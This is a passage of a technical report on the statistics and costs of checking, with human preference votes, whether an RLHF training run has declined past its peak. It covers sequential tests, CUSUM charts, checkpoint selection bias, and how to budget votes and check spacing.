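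None of these methods avoids the inverse-square rule for small margins. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (Singh and Chowdhury, 2026) used an e-process to decide when one answer had a true majority among a model's outputs. The number of outputs needed was inversely proportional to the KL distance between the two possibilities the test had to distinguish. For a win rate near 50%, that distance is about 2δ², so the number needed again grows in proportion to 1/δ².

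A separate guarantee for each type of prompt also takes more votes. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, calculates that with J equally common types, separate confidence sequences need at least about J times as many votes as a single pooled one. A developer who only needs to know the overall win rate should pool the votes.

### Savings in language-model evaluations

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to the scores of 206 vision-language models on a large public leaderboard. Stopping when a model's score was accurate to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60%. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically needed the full dataset.

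These savings are relative to a benchmark of about 14,400 examples, far more than most comparisons need, so a check of 618 votes has less room for savings. Arviv and colleagues report that their method separated 76% of model pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples, but their method could continue past 1,200, up to the full benchmark. They suggest using the method for human annotation but didn't test it there.

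CELEUS reached its target precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated samples than other methods. Much of this reduction probably comes from choosing informative samples and using other models to predict the results of the rest, rather than from the e-process, whose main purpose is to keep the intervals valid.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a Bayesian method that combines a prior distribution with the data. The method normally stops when the 97% credible interval, which contains the true score with 97% probability under the model, is less than 5 points wide. In nine tests with about 200 items and 10 repetitions each, it eliminated 57% to 97% of the planned trials. Scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average.

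The method assumes random item order, a correctly specified statistical model and exchangeable observations, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint distribution. A Bayesian interval is calculated the same way regardless of why sampling stopped, but that doesn't guarantee its error rate. In one simulation, intervals with a nominal 94% probability contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Sampling until the interval reaches a fixed width is also poorly suited to a stop check, because it can require many more votes than are needed to show a large fall. For independent votes near a 50% win rate, a 97% interval 5 percentage points wide takes about 1,900 votes.

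*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening evaluations, reaches the same general conclusion that the savings from sequential testing depend on difficulty, and that comparing two close models may take almost the whole benchmark. Checkpoints from one run are often close, so a developer can expect to save votes mainly when the new checkpoint is clearly better or much worse.

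Software companies have a similar problem when they release updates. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes Netflix's canary tests, which give a new version to a small share of users before everyone else. Engineers wanted to catch faults quickly, so they repeatedly ran tests designed to be used once, which produces false alarms. Netflix replaced these with sequential tests that halt a faulty release while controlling the false alarm rate.

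Two features of Netflix's method are relevant to a stop check. It has a second stopping rule that ends the test when any remaining difference is too small to matter. Without this rule, a test of a harmless update could run indefinitely. The method also compares whole distributions instead of averages. The average time for a video to start might stay the same while a few users wait much longer, just as an unchanged win rate can hide a few very bad outputs.

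### Repeating the check on new checkpoints

When each check uses new votes, the errors are approximately independent. If every check has a 5% chance of a false stop, the chance of at least one in K checks is

1 − 0.95^K

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent checks is 40%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% equally among the planned checks. The table shows how this affects a check that must detect a fall to 45%.

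| Planned checks | Chance of a false stop with 5% tests | Corrected level per check | Votes per check for 80% power | Power with 618 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 618 | 80% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% | 1,004 | 56% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | 1,168 | 46% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% | 1,331 | 37% |

Pocock's per-look levels are too lenient for separate checks, because they assume that successive looks share data. Using the 1.06% level for ten separate checks would give a total error rate of about 10%.

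The correction adds fewer votes with Wald's test than with fixed samples. At a level of 0.5% and 80% power, a check takes about 310 votes on average if quality hasn't changed, up from 270 at the 5% level. Ten checks of a run with no change would take about 3,100 votes, compared with 11,680 with fixed samples. A real fall to 45% takes about 750 votes to resolve. For an e-process, the equivalent correction raises the required wealth from 20 to 200.

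The developer can divide the 5% unequally among the checks. If a fall is unlikely early in the run, the developer could allow 0.1% for each of the first five checks and 0.9% for each of the last five. Each of the last five would then need about 1,030 votes, instead of the 1,168 needed with an equal split.

The 40% figure is also a worst case, because it applies when every checkpoint is exactly as good as the one it is compared with. If each new checkpoint's true win rate is 52.5%, a 618-vote check at the 5% level has about a 0.2% chance of a false stop, and ten such checks have about a 2% chance of at least one. False stops are much more common once improvement has leveled off, when they also do less harm. A developer who expects quality to level off and then improve again has the most reason to make the full correction.

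Low power at one check matters less if the fall persists, because later checks can catch it. With 46% power, the chance of missing the same fall at three checks in a row is about 16%. But testing each check separately ignores the evidence from earlier ones, and three win rates of 46% in a row are much stronger evidence of a fall than one.

### Adding up small shortfalls

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence over time. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to E. S. Page's work on industrial quality control. Walter Shewhart's earlier control charts judged each measurement by itself and could be slow to detect a small change.

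To detect a fall to 45%, compare each new checkpoint with the same reference checkpoint and calculate

S = max(0, previous S + 47.5 − w)

Here w is the current checkpoint's win rate in percent, and S starts at zero. The value 47.5% is halfway between no change and the fall the developer wants to detect. S increases when w is below 47.5% and decreases when w is above it. Because S can't go below zero, early high win rates can't hide a later fall.

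Suppose each check has 200 votes, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. By a standard approximation, stopping when S passes 9 gives about a 5% chance of a false stop over ten checks if every checkpoint is as good as the reference. One run might look like this:

| Check | Win rate | 47.5 − win rate | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 49.0% | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 46.0% | +1.5 | 1.5 |
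| 4 | 45.0% | +2.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 48.0% | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 44.5% | +3.0 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 44.5% | +3.0 | 9.5 |

The developer stops after check 7. No single check would have shown a fall, because even an uncorrected one-sided 5% test of 200 votes requires a win rate of about 44.2% or lower. A rule that waits for several declines in a row would have restarted its count at check 5, whereas the CUSUM fell by only half a point there. S was last at zero after check 2, which suggests that the decline began around then and that checkpoints saved around that time are good candidates to keep.

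If the true win rate stays at 45%, this chart takes about 4.3 checks on average to detect the fall. Separate 200-vote tests, each at the 0.5% level, have a similar total risk of a false stop but take about 8.1. If the win rate drops to 40%, both methods take fewer than two checks on average. The CUSUM is therefore most useful for the slow declines that a single check tends to miss.

Veeravalli and Banerjee report that the CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given average time between false alarms if observations are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known. A training run doesn't meet these conditions exactly, because quality declines gradually and by an unknown amount. A change in the raters' standards could also shift several checks in the same direction, and the CUSUM would add up that shift as if quality had fallen.

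Once fresh votes show that a newer checkpoint is better than the reference, the developer should make it the new reference and reset S to zero. If the number of votes varies between checks, the developer should weight each check's contribution to S by its number of votes and adjust the threshold.

### Why later checkpoints seem worse than the best one

A developer often measures every checkpoint against the starting model and treats the one with the highest win rate as the best so far. That checkpoint's measured win rate is probably higher than its true win rate, because the developer is more likely to pick a checkpoint that received favorable votes by chance.

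Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true win rate of 65% against the starting model, and each gets 200 votes. The standard error of each measured win rate is about 3.4 points. On average, the highest of ten independent normal measurements is 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the best measured win rate will be about 70%. If the next checkpoint is just as good, its expected measurement is still 65%, and quality will seem to have dropped by about 5 points.

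The usual test is unreliable when the developer compares the new measurement with the old maximum. With a one-sided 5% test for the difference between two win rates, the chance of a false stop is about 25%. Lowering the significance level doesn't remove the bias, and adding checkpoints increases it.

The simplest remedy is to ignore the votes that led to the checkpoint's selection and have raters directly compare new outputs from the chosen checkpoint and the current one. Luck in the earlier votes then doesn't affect the result. The chosen checkpoint may not be the best one, but the new win rate fairly measures the difference between the two checkpoints.

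The prompts, outputs and votes should all be new. Some of the luck may come from unusually good outputs, and new raters judging the old pairs would see those same outputs. Under the earlier noise model with 72% agreement, about 44% of the variance in votes comes from the particular pairs of outputs, so new votes on the old pairs would still leave a little over 2 points of the 5-point advantage.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, used this approach to confirm its choice of checkpoint. It kept 100 prompts sealed until after choosing a finalist and fixing the rule for accepting it. The finalist had to beat both an earlier checkpoint and another training run by at least 10 percentage points of net preference, with both confidence intervals above zero. An AI judge made the comparisons. The same procedure works with people, but a 10-point lead corresponds to a 55% win rate,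 so a human version would need far more than 100 prompts.

The other remedy is to fit a smooth curve to all the checks instead of picking out the highest point. The formula from Gao and colleagues is convenient for this. If human preference follows it and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of beating the starting model are

log[w / (1 − w)] = αd − βd log d

Here w is the win rate as a fraction, and d is again the square root of the KL distance. The equation is linear in α and β, so ordinary logistic regression can estimate them, using d and d log d as the two predictors and no constant term. The estimated peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

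Fitting a two-parameter curve to ten equally informative checks gives estimates whose variance is, on average, one-fifth that of the individual measurements. In the example, this reduces a typical standard error from 3.4 points to about 1.5. One lucky check also has much less influence on the estimated peak, because the curve is fitted to all ten.

The estimates can still be wrong if the curve has the wrong shape. For example, a smooth formula will understate a sudden collapse. A more flexible curve is safer but needs more data. It helps to check whether the latest measurements fall consistently below the curve, and to collect new votes on the checkpoint nearest the estimated peak before returning to it.

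Refitting the curve after every check also brings back the problem of repeated looks, because each fit reuses the earlier votes. The developer can estimate the false-stop rate by simulating many runs in which quality levels off but never falls, and applying the complete procedure to each. If the procedure stops too many of these runs, the developer can make the rule stricter until the rate is acceptable.

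## What does a check cost in money and time?

Paying crowd workers for 618 votes on short answers costs about $200, and preparing the check can cost several times that. The same number of votes from specialists comparing long pieces of professional work can cost more than $50,000. On a large training run, waiting for the votes may cost more than buying them because the chips are so expensive.

The cost of a check has a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of votes:

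C = F + cn

Here F is the fixed cost, c is the price of a usable vote, and n is the number of votes from the earlier power calculation.

### Crowd workers

The cost of a vote depends on a rater's hourly cost and how long a comparison takes. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, recommends paying them at least $12 an hour (*What is your pricing?*). Business customers also pay a fee of about 43%, which brings the cost to $17.14 an hour. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took an average of 56 to 57 seconds per judgment, not counting long pauses. At $17.14 an hour, that is about $0.27 a vote.

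The price of a simple vote seems to have changed little since 2023, when Dubois and colleagues paid $300 per 1,000 comparisons, or $0.30 each. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. *EgoVoice* (2026) reports spending about $200 on three comparisons of voice assistants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each comparison produced 252 to 267 valid judgments, at about $0.26 per judgment.

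Judgments cost more when participants have more to read. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), participants read a person's message history, then guessed which of two responses that person had written. The 3,600 judgments cost about $2,880 including fees, or $0.80 each.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) assumes $1.30 for each human preference sample, based on the labor costs of a 2022 project, so the more recent payments are a better guide to the price of a single vote.

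Developers also pay for votes they later discard. *EgoVoice* discarded 11% to 16% of its judgments because some workers failed an attention test. Discarding 13% would raise the price per usable vote from $0.27 to about $0.31. The increase was much larger in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of labeling rather than preferences, where excluding unreliable workers raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33.

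Better raters can be worth a higher price. Under the earlier noise model, raising agreement from 65% to 72% cuts the number of votes needed by about a third, so a developer could pay up to 47% more per vote without increasing the total cost.

### Long answers and specialists

Long answers take much more time to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult question about a document. At Prolific's rate, each choice costs $2.00, or about $2.30 after the same allowance for discarded votes.

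Raters took only 9% longer when they also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons. This could be a quick way to find out what has gone wrong with a checkpoint. Spoken explanations take longer, adding about five minutes per item in *PERSONAJUDGE*.

Specialists charge more per hour. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports vendor rates of $28 to $90 an hour, depending on the rater's country and education. At those rates, a seven-minute comparison costs about $3.30 to $10.50.

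Legal work is at the upper end of that range. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores from practicing lawyers. They valued the lawyers' time at about $48,500, using $125 an hour for some and $1,000 for others, though many worked for free. Comparisons took less than half as long as rubric scores. If both tasks used the same mix of lawyers, the time spent on each comparison was worth at most about $10.50 on average.

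*GDPval* is the closest guide to the cost of judging long agent transcripts, although its experts compared finished documents and files rather than the steps an agent took. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to review work on a task for the first time. That time costs $86 at median wages for the relevant occupations, but *GDPval* warns that experts with this much experience probably cost more.

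The table shows which prices are firm and which are estimates.

| Type of comparison | Price per vote | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, short voice-assistant clips | $0.26 | Approximate spending reported by *EgoVoice* |
| Crowd workers, short answers | $0.27 | Published Prolific rate and measured time |
| Crowd workers, choice after reading a message history | $0.80 | Approximate spending reported by *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* |
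| Crowd workers, long answers | $2.00 | Published Prolific rate and time measured in another study |
| Lawyers, legal documents | Up to $10.50 | Estimate from the value Yang and colleagues assigned to lawyers' time |
| Specialists, long professional work | $86 | Wage-based estimate from *GDPval*, probably low |

Only Prolific's hourly rate and fee are firm published prices. Using employees as raters can also mean paying a platform fee on top of their wages. In 2024, AWS charged $0.21 for each evaluation a customer's own team completed on its platform.

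### The fixed cost

Before collecting useful votes, a developer has to choose prompts, write instructions, set up the voting page and train raters. Stiennon and colleagues first did many comparisons themselves, then drafted instructions and built their own website. They gave new labelers paid training and kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Dubois and colleagues tested 34 crowd workers on 25 questions and kept 16.

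Neither team reports a separate price for this work, so the following figures are assumptions. Training 50 raters for 15 minutes each at $17.14 an hour costs $214. A day of staff time to prepare the check costs $800 at $100 an hour. Renting eight chips for an hour to generate the answers costs about $24. The fixed cost is about $1,040, compared with $155 for 500 short-answer votes at $0.31 each.

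A check of 3,000 votes needs more raters to limit the effect of each rater's preferences. With 200 raters, it would cost about $2,600 in total, compared with $1,200 for the 500-vote check. Later checks cost less if the developer can reuse the same raters and instructions.

The cost of generating outputs grows with the number of votes, because each vote normally uses a new pair. But generating outputs is usually cheap compared with judging them. *GDPval*'s cost ratios imply that GPT-5 produced a piece of work for about $0.76, less than 1% of the cost of an expert's review.

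### Time to get the votes

At 57 seconds each, 500 votes take about 8 hours of work and 3,000 take about 48. A pool of 50 raters could finish the 500-vote check in about ten minutes each, so most of the wait would come from recruiting and training them.

Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast* says responses can start arriving within hours. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), each crowd study produced roughly 6,000 labels within two days, while students took several weeks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* collected 2,000 to 3,000 preference labels a week with fewer than 20 annotators. At that pace, a 618-vote check would take about two days, and 40,000 votes would take 13 to 20 weeks.

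Specialists take longer. At 109 minutes per vote, 618 votes require about 1,120 hours, or more than 22 hours from each of 50 experts.

### A budget at current prices

The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip for AI training. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median list prices for November 2026 of $3.92 an hour on demand and $3.26 reserved. Actual rentals can cost less. In mid-October, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists $2.82.

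The following budget assumes a run on 256 H100s at $3 an hour each:

256 × 24 × $3 ≈ $18,400 a day

Using $2.74 or $3.92 instead gives about $16,800 or $24,100. The number of chips is an assumption, and newer chips cost more per hour but do more work.

In the earlier example of a run past its peak, 500 votes could detect a fall to about 44.5%. A check with 3,000 votes could detect the fall at about 50% past the peak, and one with 40,000 could detect it at about 25% past. The table gives the cost of the votes alone and the days of training the same money would buy.

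| Type of comparison | 500 votes | 3,000 votes | 40,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, short answers ($0.31) | $155 (0.01 days) | $930 (0.05 days) | $12,400 (0.7 days) |
| Crowd workers, long answers ($2.30) | $1,150 (0.06 days) | $6,900 (0.4 days) | $92,000 (5 days) |
| Specialists, seven-minute comparison ($10.50) | $5,250 (0.3 days) | $31,500 (1.7 days) | $420,000 (23 days) |
| Specialists, long professional work ($86) | $43,000 (2.3 days) | $258,000 (14 days) | $3.44 million (187 days) |

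For short answers, even 40,000 votes cost less than a day of training. Time and recruitment are bigger obstacles than money, because the votes take more than 600 hours of work. If votes from the same rater have a correlation of 0.01, the check needs more than 400 raters, and keeping the total near 40,000 votes requires several times that many.

How the price of a check compares with the price of training depends heavily on the size of the run. A day of training on eight H100s costs $576, which is less than the cost of 3,000 short-answer votes. A day on 4,096 H100s costs about $295,000, and 3,000 of the seven-minute specialist votes cost about a tenth of that.

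### The cost of not checking

If a run peaks at time t* and ends at time T, the compute spent after the peak costs

g(T − t*)

where g is the daily cost of the chips. In the PPO experiment by Dubois and colleagues, completing the run would have meant spending 80% to 90% of the compute after the peak.

But most of their methods took less than two hours to run on eight A100 chips, which would cost at most about $31 at Sarı's current median price, while evaluating one model on 805 prompts cost $242. For a run this small, it makes more sense to finish training and then ask raters to compare the saved checkpoints.

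On large runs, a check can cost far less than the training it would save. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, and their training data also took thousands of labeler hours. On the 256-chip run, training for four days past the peak would waste about $73,700, roughly 60 times the cost of a 618-vote check on short answers.

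The developer also has to count the cost of false stops. If R days of training remain and would produce an improvement worth V, a false stop loses V but saves gR in compute, so its net cost is V − gR. If the improvement is worth less than the compute, the false stop saves money.

Let q be the probability that quality has fallen for good, α the chance of a false stop and β the chance of a missed fall. The expected net saving from a check is

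q(1 − β)gR − (1 − q)α(V − gR) − C

For the 256-chip run with four days left, suppose q is 20%, α is 5%, β is 20% and V is $200,000. A 618-vote check costs about $1,230 including setup. The expected saving on compute is $11,800 and the expected loss from false stops is $5,050, so the net saving after paying for the check is about $5,500.

In this example, the expected cost of a false stop is about four times the cost of the check. This estimate is probably too high, because a run that is still improving is less likely to fail the check. It also leaves out the value of choosing a better checkpoint, which may matter more than the compute. The value of the remaining improvement is the hardest figure to estimate, and it can't be taken from published prices.

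### Pausing or training on

While votes come in, the developer can pause the run or keep training. Suppose the results take W days. If the chips can do other work worth a share u of their cost during a pause, and restarting the run costs r, then

cost of pausing = (1 − u)gW + r

The developer pays this whatever the result. Training on wastes compute only if the check leads to a stop, because the developer then discards the extra steps. If s is the probability of stopping,

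cost of training on = sgW

where s = q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α. With the probabilities in the previous example, s is 20%.

If the results take two days and the chips sit idle, pausing the 256-chip run costs about $36,900. Continuing to train during the wait has an expected cost of about $7,400. Ignoring restart costs, pausing is cheaper only if the chips can do other work worth more than 80% of what they cost to run.

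Pausing training during a check saves no money if the chips would otherwise sit idle, because the developer pays for them either way. Each pause also delays the end of training by two days, even when quality is still improving. Continuing to train is the better default, as long as the developer saves checkpoints and doesn't release any new ones before the results arrive.

Pausing makes more sense when another project can use the chips immediately, or between rounds of iterated RLHF, when the developer has to collect new comparisons anyway. A developer who rents by the hour could return the chips but may struggle to get them back. Sarı found confirmed availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of listings for the newer B200.

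Faster results are valuable under either choice. In the example, each day of waiting while training continues has an expected cost of about $3,700. Doubling the raters' pay would add about $190 to a 618-vote check on short answers, so it would be worthwhile if it brought the results even two hours sooner.

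## Is it better to check more often or to sample more at each check?

Checks of about 750 to 1,000 votes are usually best for detecting a sudden fall to a 45% win rate. If a developer can afford more votes, it is mostly better to add checks than to enlarge them. Smaller, more frequent checks can do about as well if the developer combines evidence across checks or if quality declines slowly.

### The question in industrial quality control

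Factory inspectors who used Shewhart charts faced the same choice. They measured a few parts at regular intervals and looked for a fault whenever the average fell outside set limits. Measuring 5 parts every hour costs about the same as measuring 20 every four hours, but which plan detects a fault sooner depends on the fault.

*On the Most Economical Sample Size for Controlling the Mean* (Weiler, 1952) derives a simple formula for the sample size that detects a given change with the least inspection. Minimizing inspection alone would mislead a developer who uses a 5% test at every check, because it ignores false stops. Checks of 100 votes detect a fall to 45% after about 385 votes on average, compared with about 770 for checks of 618, but they produce six times as many false stops for the same total number of votes.

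In 1956, Duncan put the costs into one model and showed how to choose the sample size, the interval between checks and the control limits together to bring average net income close to its maximum. He assumed that the process keeps running while staff search for the cause of an alarm, much as a developer might keep training while votes come in, and he left out the cost of repairs.

Goel, Jain and Wu (1968), in *An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts*, found that the problem splits into two parts. They solved one equation for the sample size and control limit, then calculated the interval directly from another. The training-run model below splits in a similar way.

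*Control Charts and the Efficient Allocation of Sampling Resources* (Reynolds and Stoumbos, 2004) compares frequent single observations with less frequent groups, keeping the number of observations per hour fixed. Charts that combine evidence over time, such as the CUSUM and the EWMA (a moving average that gives recent observations more weight), worked best with single observations taken as often as possible. The Shewhart chart, which judges each sample separately, worked best with groups, but even then it did worse than the other charts on almost every measure. The comparison covered lasting shifts, brief shifts and slow drifts.

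### A cost model for a training run

Suppose a developer checks the run every h steps, with n votes per check. The model needs six other quantities:

- a is the fixed cost of a check, and c is the price of a vote.
- α is the chance that a check causes a false stop, and F is the cost of a false stop. (F stood for the fixed cost of a check in the previous section.)
- λ is the chance per step that a fall begins, and M is the cost of each step of training after it begins.

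P is the power of the check, so it depends on n, α and the size of the fall.

Each check costs a + cn + αF on average, where αF is the average cost of false stops. Dividing by h gives the cost per step.

A fall begins, on average, halfway between two checks, so the next check comes h/2 steps later. Each missed fall adds another h steps. If every check has the same power and uses new votes, the average number of misses is 1/P − 1, and the average detection delay is

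h/2 + h(1/P − 1) = h(1/P − 1/2)

Falls begin at rate λ and cost M per step, so the total cost per step is

(a + cn + αF)/h + λMh(1/P − 1/2)

The first term shrinks as the checks get further apart, and the second grows. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives the best spacing:

h* = √[ (a + cn + αF) / (λM(1/P − 1/2)) ]

At this spacing, checks and false stops cost the developer as much as undetected falls do. If falls become four times as likely or four times as costly, the developer should check twice as often.

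Substituting h* back into the total gives

2√[ λM(a + cn + αF)(1/P − 1/2) ]

Only the last two factors depend on n. The best number of votes therefore minimizes

(a + cn + αF)(1/P − 1/2)

and doesn't depend on λ or M. A developer can settle the size of a check without knowing when quality will peak, which is usually the hardest thing to predict. If training continues while votes come in, the wait adds a cost that is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect either choice.

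Deeb and Hryniewicz (2008), in *An approximate economically optimal inspection interval for production processes*, derived a closely related formula for production runs of limited length. When catching a fault is very valuable, their interval equals h* multiplied by √(r/(1 + r)), where r is the number of faults expected in the run. Their results suggest that small errors in spacing matter little. In one example, the approximate interval was 9% shorter than the exact optimum but reduced the net gain by only 0.1%. However, they tested values of r of 10 or more and assumed that workers repair the process after each fault, whereas a training run usually peaks once and then ends.

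### A worked example

Take a margin of 0.05, a one-sided 5% test, no fixed cost, and a false stop that costs as much as 10,000 votes. The expected cost of false stops is then 500 votes per check, and the best n minimizes

(n + 500)(1/P − 1/2)

To calculate the spacing, suppose that the earlier 256-chip run completes 200 steps a day. Each step then costs about $92, as much as roughly 300 short-answer votes. Suppose also that a fall begins once every 2,000 steps on average.

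| Votes per check | Power | Best spacing, in steps | Total cost compared with the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 35 | 56% higher |
| 250 | 47% | 56 | 21% higher |
| 500 | 72% | 87 | 4% higher |
| 750 | 86% | 112 | Lowest |
| 1,000 | 94% | 133 | 2% higher |
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 182 | 23% higher |

The best schedule is a check of about 750 votes every 112 steps, or just over half a day. Anything from 500 to 1,000 votes per check costs almost the same, provided the developer adjusts the spacing to match.

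In factory models, too, the expected cost changes little near the optimum. In an example from *An Approximate Approach to the Economic Design of x̅ Charts* (Cox, 2013), raising the sample size from 19 to 30 and the interval between samples from 1.15 to 1.45 hours, with a slight change in the control limit, increased the expected cost by less than 1%. A developer doesn't need precise estimates of these costs to choose a reasonable plan.

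When each check has a fixed setup cost, it is better to check less often and collect more votes each time. If setup costs as much as 1,000 votes, the best number of votes per check rises from 750 to about 1,000, and the best interval between checks grows by about half. Reusing prompts, instructions and trained raters lowers the setup cost, which makes frequent checks more practical.

Checks need more votes when the margin is smaller, but the best number grows more slowly than the inverse square of the margin. For a fall to 47.5%, keeping the same power would take four times as many votes, or about 3,000. The check with the lowest total cost has about 2,000 votes and 73% power, because a few more missed falls cost less than another 1,000 votes.

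### When false stops are cheap or expensive

In the example, checking every 112 steps gives about 18 checks in a 2,000-step run. If quality never changed, the chance of at least one false stop would be 60%. This risk is acceptable only because each false stop costs about $3,100, the same as 34 steps of training.

False stops can be far more expensive. The one in the previous section's example had a net cost of about $126,000, roughly the price of 400,000 short-answer votes. The next table shows how the best check changes with the cost of a false stop, first with the significance level fixed at 5% and then with the best level for each cost.

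| Cost of a false stop, in votes | Best size at the 5% level | Power | Best level | Best size at that level | Extra total cost of keeping 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 350 | 59% | 20% | 210 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 750 | 86% | 2.5% | 840 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 1,300 | 98% | 0.25% | 1,530 | 68% |
| 400,000 | 1,700 | 99% | 0.06% | 1,950 | 181% |

When false stops are expensive, it is better to tighten the significance level than to buy more votes and keep it at 5%. Extra votes raise the power, which is already high, but the check still halts one unchanged run in twenty. If a false stop costs as much as 400,000 votes, using a much stricter level and slightly more votes cuts the total cost by almost two-thirds.

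At the other extreme, if a false stop is less harmful than wasting about 800 votes, the best check size in the model at a 5% level is a few dozen votes or fewer. Checking constantly would make sense if a false stop did almost no harm.

A developer can limit the cost of a false alarm by following a failed check with a second, larger one before ending the run. A false alarm then costs about as much as the second check. If the second check uses 1,000 votes, the table suggests a first check of about 200 votes at a 20% significance level. An unchanged checkpoint would trigger the second check one time in five. The second check can also miss a real fall, so the plan's overall power is lower than the first check's.

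### Dividing a fixed budget

Many developers have a fixed number of votes per run and want to limit the total chance of a false stop. Suppose they have 5,000 votes and a 5% limit, divided equally among evenly spaced checks, with the last at the end of the run. A sudden fall to 45% is equally likely to begin at any point. The last column shows the average share of the run between the start of the fall and its detection, or the end of the run if no earlier check detects it.

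| Checks | Votes per check | Level per check | Power | Average delay, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 2.5% | 99.9% | 25% |
| 3 | 1,667 | 1.7% | 97% | 17% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1% | 80% | 14% |
| 10 | 500 | 0.5% | 37% | 18% |
| 20 | 250 | 0.25% | 11% | 26% |

Five checks are best, although four or six do almost as well. Twenty checks are slightly worse than two, because each has so few votes and such a strict threshold that it misses the fall almost nine times out of ten.

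If the budget doubles to 10,000 votes, the best plan has eight or nine checks of about 1,100 to 1,250 votes each, and the average delay falls to 8% of the run. Most of the extra votes go to additional checks. Each check also grows slightly, mainly because more checks require a stricter threshold.

### Spacing checks unevenly

The model assumes that a fall is equally likely to begin at every step, but a peak is often more likely in some periods than in others. Since the best spacing is proportional to 1/√λ, a developer who thinks a peak is four times as likely in the second half of training as in the first should check twice as often in the second half. The number of votes per check can stay the same.

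*Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986) used Duncan's model to relate the best interval to the current rate of disturbances, and proposed that factories switch intervals when that rate changes. A factory can estimate the rate from repeated faults, but a developer usually has to estimate the peak from earlier runs with similar settings, and a new reward model can move it a long way.

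### Carrying evidence between checks

So far, the developer has judged each check separately. The CUSUM chart described earlier combines results across checks, so a small check that misses a fall still contributes evidence.

To compare the two methods, Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, provide a convenient approximation. They use it in a cost model that chooses the sample size, interval and stopping threshold together. The average number of checks before a CUSUM stops is

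(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

Here Δ is the average amount each check adds to the running total, in standard errors, and b is the stopping threshold, in the same units, plus 1.166. If Δ is zero, the formula gives b².

The earlier CUSUM used 200 votes per check and a threshold of 9 percentage points. One standard error is 3.54 points, so b is 3.71. At a true win rate of 45%, each check adds 2.5 points on average, so Δ is 0.707 and the formula gives the earlier figure of 4.3 checks. At 47.5%, each check adds zero on average and the formula gives about 13.8 checks.

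Suppose the developer buys two votes for every step of training. The table compares three plans with about the same rate of false stops, roughly one per 20,000 steps. For each plan, it shows the average number of steps between a sudden fall and the stop.

| Win rate after the fall | 800 votes every 400 steps, separate tests | 200 votes every 100 steps, separate tests | 200 votes every 100 steps, CUSUM |
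|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 120 | 130 |
| 45% | 310 | 760 | 380 |
| 47.5% | 1,330 | 3,200 | 1,330 |

The approximation is less accurate for large falls, so the CUSUM figure for 40% comes from a direct calculation.

When each check is tested separately, dividing the votes into small checks more than doubles the delay in detecting a fall to 45% or 47.5%. The CUSUM removes most of that extra delay. It is still slower than the 800-vote checks to detect a fall to 45%, because those checks use all their votes on the newest checkpoint. But it detects a fall to 40% sooner and a fall to 47.5% equally fast.

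These results support the advice from Reynolds and Stoumbos to combine evidence when sampling often, but sampling one vote at a time goes too far, because each human check has some costs that don't depend on the number of votes. If those fixed costs equalled the cost of 100 votes, the total cost would rise by 50% with 200-vote checks and by 12.5% with 800-vote checks.

Wang and Lee (2012), in *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes*, use a method that updates the probability that a process has gone wrong after every sample. The best interval between samples was as short as possible when samples were free, and it grew as the cost of taking a sample rose. If a developer already has a rating system in place, 200 to 400 votes per check is probably a sensible range for a CUSUM.

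### When quality falls gradually

The calculations above assume that the win rate drops suddenly and then stays the same. In the earlier example of a smooth decline, performance peaks at step 400 and the margin grows roughly with the square of the distance past the peak, so there is little to detect soon after the peak.

For a check of 750 votes at the 5% level, the power is:

- 9% at step 500
- 35% at step 600
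- 84% at step 700
- 99.7% at step 800

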